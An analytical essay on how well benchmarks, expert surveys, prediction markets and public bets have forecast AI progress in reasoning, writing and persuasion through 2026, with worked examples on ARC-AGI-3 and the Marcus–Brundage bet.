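Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in 2026. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best models scored under 1% when the test launched in March. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, a result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

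Because no score can exceed 100%, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. On the most common version, the logistic curve, a score of p rises in such a way that

ln(p / (1 − p))

grows by the same amount every month. This quantity is −4.60 at a score of 1% and 0.86 at 70.3%, so over the eight months from March to November it grows by about 0.68 a month. After two months it is about −3.23, which corresponds to a score of 3.8%. A straight line through 1% in March and 3.8% in May reaches only 12% by November.

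Even if forecasters had known in advance that the scores would follow an S-curve, their forecasts would have depended heavily on small differences in the early scores. An S-curve through the first two points would have predicted 47% for November if the May score had been 3%, and 88% if it had been 5%. A few lucky games could produce that two-point difference in the May score.

The real scores did not follow this curve. It passes through 38% in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A forecaster who then fitted a new S-curve to the March and September scores would have predicted 90% for November, and a straight line would have given 83%, both well above the actual score of 70.3%. Scores jump when a company releases a much better model, and a smooth curve can't predict the date or size of the next jump.

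The test setup can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes testing GPT-5.6 with one setting that let it keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed long conversations so that it could continue. When ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning.

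Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the adapter. That is only partly fair, because a person playing the games also remembers their own reasoning, so the adapter may well give the better comparison with people. But a forecaster who compares a March score from the standard setup with a September score from the adapter will mistake a change in the test for progress in the model.

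### Ceilings, leaked questions and weak human baselines

A test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. With the adapter, Astra had almost no room to improve after September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. The standard score rose by 7.6 points over the same period, but someone looking only at the two scores with the adapter would think progress had stopped.

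Even a test with no maximum score can run out of hard tasks. METR measures how long a human professional would need for the software tasks that AI completes half of the time. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR could not produce harder tasks quickly enough to keep measuring the models.

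METR's human times may also overstate AI's ability, because the professionals it timed had never seen the code before. Wiblin thinks that people who knew the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, METR's figures would be ten times too high. Even then, AI would reach any given level only about 13 months later than the chart implies, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, at four months each.

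The 50% success rate is a bigger problem for anyone who needs reliable work. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds at half of a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

Leaked test questions can raise a model's score without improving its ability. If the questions and answers end up in its training text, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out, as some models seemed to do with well-known riddles. Leaks distort the trend most when they accumulate, because newer models then score higher partly from having seen more of the test. Test makers can guard against this by keeping questions private. The ARC Prize contest on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, scores entrants on a private set, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports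 that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Leaks probably don't explain most of that rise.

Passing a human baseline can also mean less than it seems to. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark's release, although the economic effects of AI were still small. Researchers need tasks they can score quickly and repeatedly, so benchmarks favour tidy tasks over the messier work that fills most jobs.

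For writing, there is often no series of scores to extrapolate. The Epoch AI writer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for the organisation's newsletter and gave it two rounds of comments, but still preferred to start from scratch. Without scores, the writer relied on what they called "vibes-based forecasting" and gave AI a 5% chance of writing these articles better by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

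Persuasion is measured better, but a forecast based only on compute would have missed the improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o in the levers study.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can cover abilities that no test measures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, in which 352 people, or 21% of those contacted, took part. A second round in 2022 had 738 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants from six publication venues. Participants in that round received $50, and 15% of those reached took part, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

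Each researcher gave three estimates for a milestone, such as the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each researcher's estimates and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

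The table shows the milestones closest to reasoning and writing. The dates for 2022 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which used a slightly different calculation. The last column is a judgement based on the results described earlier.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2033 or earlier | Reached by 2023 |
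| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Almost certainly reached |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | 2032 | About 2030 | No clear case |
| Routinely think of and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Partly reached |
| Solve a long-standing open mathematics problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Reached |

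The last row shows the largest error. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without further human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly count, because Alpöge guided it. But Claude found, without human input, the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. The milestone arrived three years after the survey, about 24 years before the median forecast.

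The milestone about publishable theorems is harder to judge because it requires AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them. OpenAI's October manuscripts contain many results that would probably interest top journals, but people chose the problems.

Researchers in all three survey rounds expected AI to write a bestselling novel 5 to 15 years before it could prove publishable theorems. So far, AI has proved theorems first, at least when people proposed them. Respondents may have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. Far more people can write a readable novel than prove a new theorem, but a computer can check a proof, which makes it easier to train a model to prove theorems.

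Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates in the table moved 29 years earlier for publishable theorems, 24 years for the Putnam and 14 years for the bestseller, according to Alexander's comparison. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared forecast dates for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later.

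Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers' expected wait for AI to write a bestseller fell by more than half, according to AI Impacts. Their expected date for publishable theorems hardly moved. A direct comparison of one group of respondents in each round found a change of only 0.08 years, so the shift from 2037 to 2045 in the table is probably a result of the different calculations. AI advanced dramatically in mathematics soon after the 2023 survey, but it still has no clear success in fiction.

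Respondents to a separate survey in 2019 had already predicted that AI would write a bestseller by 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports that survey, gives the 2016 survey's forecast as 2059, but Grace and colleagues had published it as 2049. The forecast therefore probably moved about 15 years earlier, rather than 25.

### How wording changes the answers

Two questions in these surveys mean nearly the same thing but get very different answers. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. In the 2023 survey, the median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the 2016 survey, they were 2061 and 2138.

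An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between respondents' forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs before the question about all occupations, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties.

The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half estimated the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first question produced a forecast of 17 years and the second 34. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. Respondents with settled views should give consistent answers to both, so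 the difference suggests that many made up an estimate on the spot.

Alexander suggests that respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and give about the same delay when asked again years later. If so, the predicted date should move one year later each year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six years that a constant delay would produce.

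This could explain why the 2016 researchers looked so much better than the 2022 group. Alexander graded both rounds in 2023 and found that the 2016 group had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. The 2022 group had been too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached, and had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached by the date they were. ChatGPT reached five of these milestones about three months after the survey, although the median forecasts had been four to ten years. The group expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges Alexander cites agreed that it had reached that level in 2019.

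### Newer expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts in a project called LEAP. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2030 was probably several years too late, although the test makers regularly replace the questions and a later set could be harder.

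The panel also considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every software engineer and develops new cancer treatments. *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert gave it a 23% chance. However, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that the experts estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario, and the institute reported this share as a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%.

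Readers would learn little about fiction even from a correctly worded probability, because the scenario combines novels with software and medicine. An expert might be confident about the software and very doubtful about the novels.

### Prediction markets and question sites

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 17 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 17%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people submit probabilities instead. Metaculus scores these once the answer is known and gives more weight to people with good records. Both kinds of forecast can change as soon as news arrives, whereas survey forecasts can change only when the survey is repeated.

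Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The rule estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1) / (n + 2), so an event that has never happened in ten trials would get a 1 in 12 chance. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. This suggests its AI forecasts had some value, but less of an advantage over a simple formula than its forecasts overall, though the AI questions may have been harder.

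Forecasts on prediction sites depend on how the question is worded. One popular Metaculus question about general AI requires a system that answers expert-level questions, passes programming interviews and assembles a Lego set. An AI could reason better than every human and still fail because it can't assemble the Lego set, so the forecast date for meeting all the requirements is a poor guide to when AI will reason well.

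Markets have an additional problem with distant events. A trader who buys a share at 90 cents and receives $1 five years later earns about 2% a year, even if the event is certain. Traders can often earn more elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct the price. Metaculus avoids this because its users don't stake money, but they also have less to lose from a careless forecast.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

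Two people who disagree must settle on criteria in advance if they want to make a public bet. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, for example, offered even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones before 2026. The milestones included a score over 80% on every subject in a broad knowledge test and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion. By early 2025, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market gave them an 8% chance of winning. That year Besiroglu bet on faster progress instead, predicting that AI would produce number theory papers good enough for a leading journal within five years.

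The best-known bet on these abilities dates from 30 December 2024, when Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise. The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, with Marcus staking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000.

At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. They also say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Soon after the bet was announced, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

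A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it. The rules allow some tailoring to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The verdicts in this table are estimates as of December 2026.

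| Task | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Plausible, but no decisive test |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions about them, including about what they imply | Probably met |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Met for simple puzzle games |
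| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible, but no decisive test |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books | No evidence |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No evidence |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Arguable |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Almost certainly met |

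The books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries must involve little or no human help.

The strongest case is converting written proofs into formal ones. Marcus and Brundage later narrowed this task to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI has to convert all of them. The papers can use only theorems that are already in formal libraries or close to them. Nobody seems to have run exactly this test. But an AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which is much harder than converting a typical paper, so failure would be surprising.

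On video games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. This is good evidence of skill at unfamiliar puzzles, but "almost any new video game" also includes fast three-dimensional games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

For other tasks, evidence alone can't settle whether the criteria have been met. Testing can find bugs in a program but can't show that there are none. A proof assistant can rule out whole classes of bugs, but only if someone has stated precisely what the program should do, and non-experts rarely do that in their requests.

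"Pulitzer-caliber" is even less clear. It could mean as good as a winner, as good as a finalist, or good enough for a juror to take the book seriously, and jurors often disagree about which books those are. The judges could ask experienced readers to compare AI books with forthcoming human ones without knowing who wrote them, but the judges would still have to decide how often the AI must win. Screenplays pose a further problem because Oscars go to scripts of finished films, and an AI's script may never be filmed.

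People can disagree about whether even a major success is "Nobel-caliber." Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption behind many other results, and Claude found the main idea on its own. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or computer science, and a judge could reasonably say that one surprising algorithm is not a new paradigm.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If it fails both the books and the screenplays, it must succeed at all of the other eight. Suppose it has an even chance on scientific discovery and a 95% chance on each of the remaining seven. If the results are independent, Brundage wins 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.95⁷). A better model would improve the chances on several tasks at once, so 35% is somewhat too low with these odds, but Marcus still looks more likely to win. His advantage comes mainly from creative writing, since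 AI has already met or approached several of the other goals with a year to go.

Marcus also predicted in 2025 that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts by many people, rates this prediction correct and says AI could perhaps do only the task about novels by then.

### The record on reasoning, writing and persuasion

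Some forecasts about AI reasoning have been too optimistic and others too cautious. *2025 in AI predictions* records one forecaster's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but another company's model helped to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than a year after the deadline. In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but its own GPT-5.6 had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026.

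These errors of one or two years are small next to the 24-year error in the 2023 survey, but they don't show that enthusiasts are better forecasters in general. Most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that it would probably be smarter than any single human that year. The compiler notes that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future, so the collected predictions are probably more optimistic than those of AI researchers as a whole.

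Forecasters did better when predicting results on well-defined tests one year ahead. In a survey of predictions for 2025, their combined forecast was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The trend method also works best over short periods, on tests where scores can still rise.

Forecasts about creative writing are harder to grade because the dates for the most important ones haven't arrived. The 2016 forecast for school essays was about three years too late. The 2023 forecast that AI would write bestselling fiction in about 2030 could still be right, but reaching the bestseller list also depends on publicity and the author's fame. A good enough novel might fail to sell, or a weaker one might sell because an AI wrote it, and neither result would show that AI writes better than professional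 novelists.

There are fewer forecasts about persuasion than about reasoning or creative writing. Grace and colleagues did not ask in their surveys when AI would persuade people better than humans do. The closest item was the job of retail salesperson, which researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do better and more cheaply by 2031, but that job also involves handling goods and payments. Altman's 2023 prediction of superhuman persuasion is too vague to grade, though the experiments with debaters and canvassers support it for short text conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests remains largely untested.

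Wiblin reports a finding by METR and others that AI tends to advance fastest where a model can get the most feedback on whether it is succeeding. This fits the gap between mathematics and fiction better than the surveyed researchers' dates did. Persuasion should fall in between, because a developer can measure a change of opinion within minutes, but each measurement requires another person to persuade.
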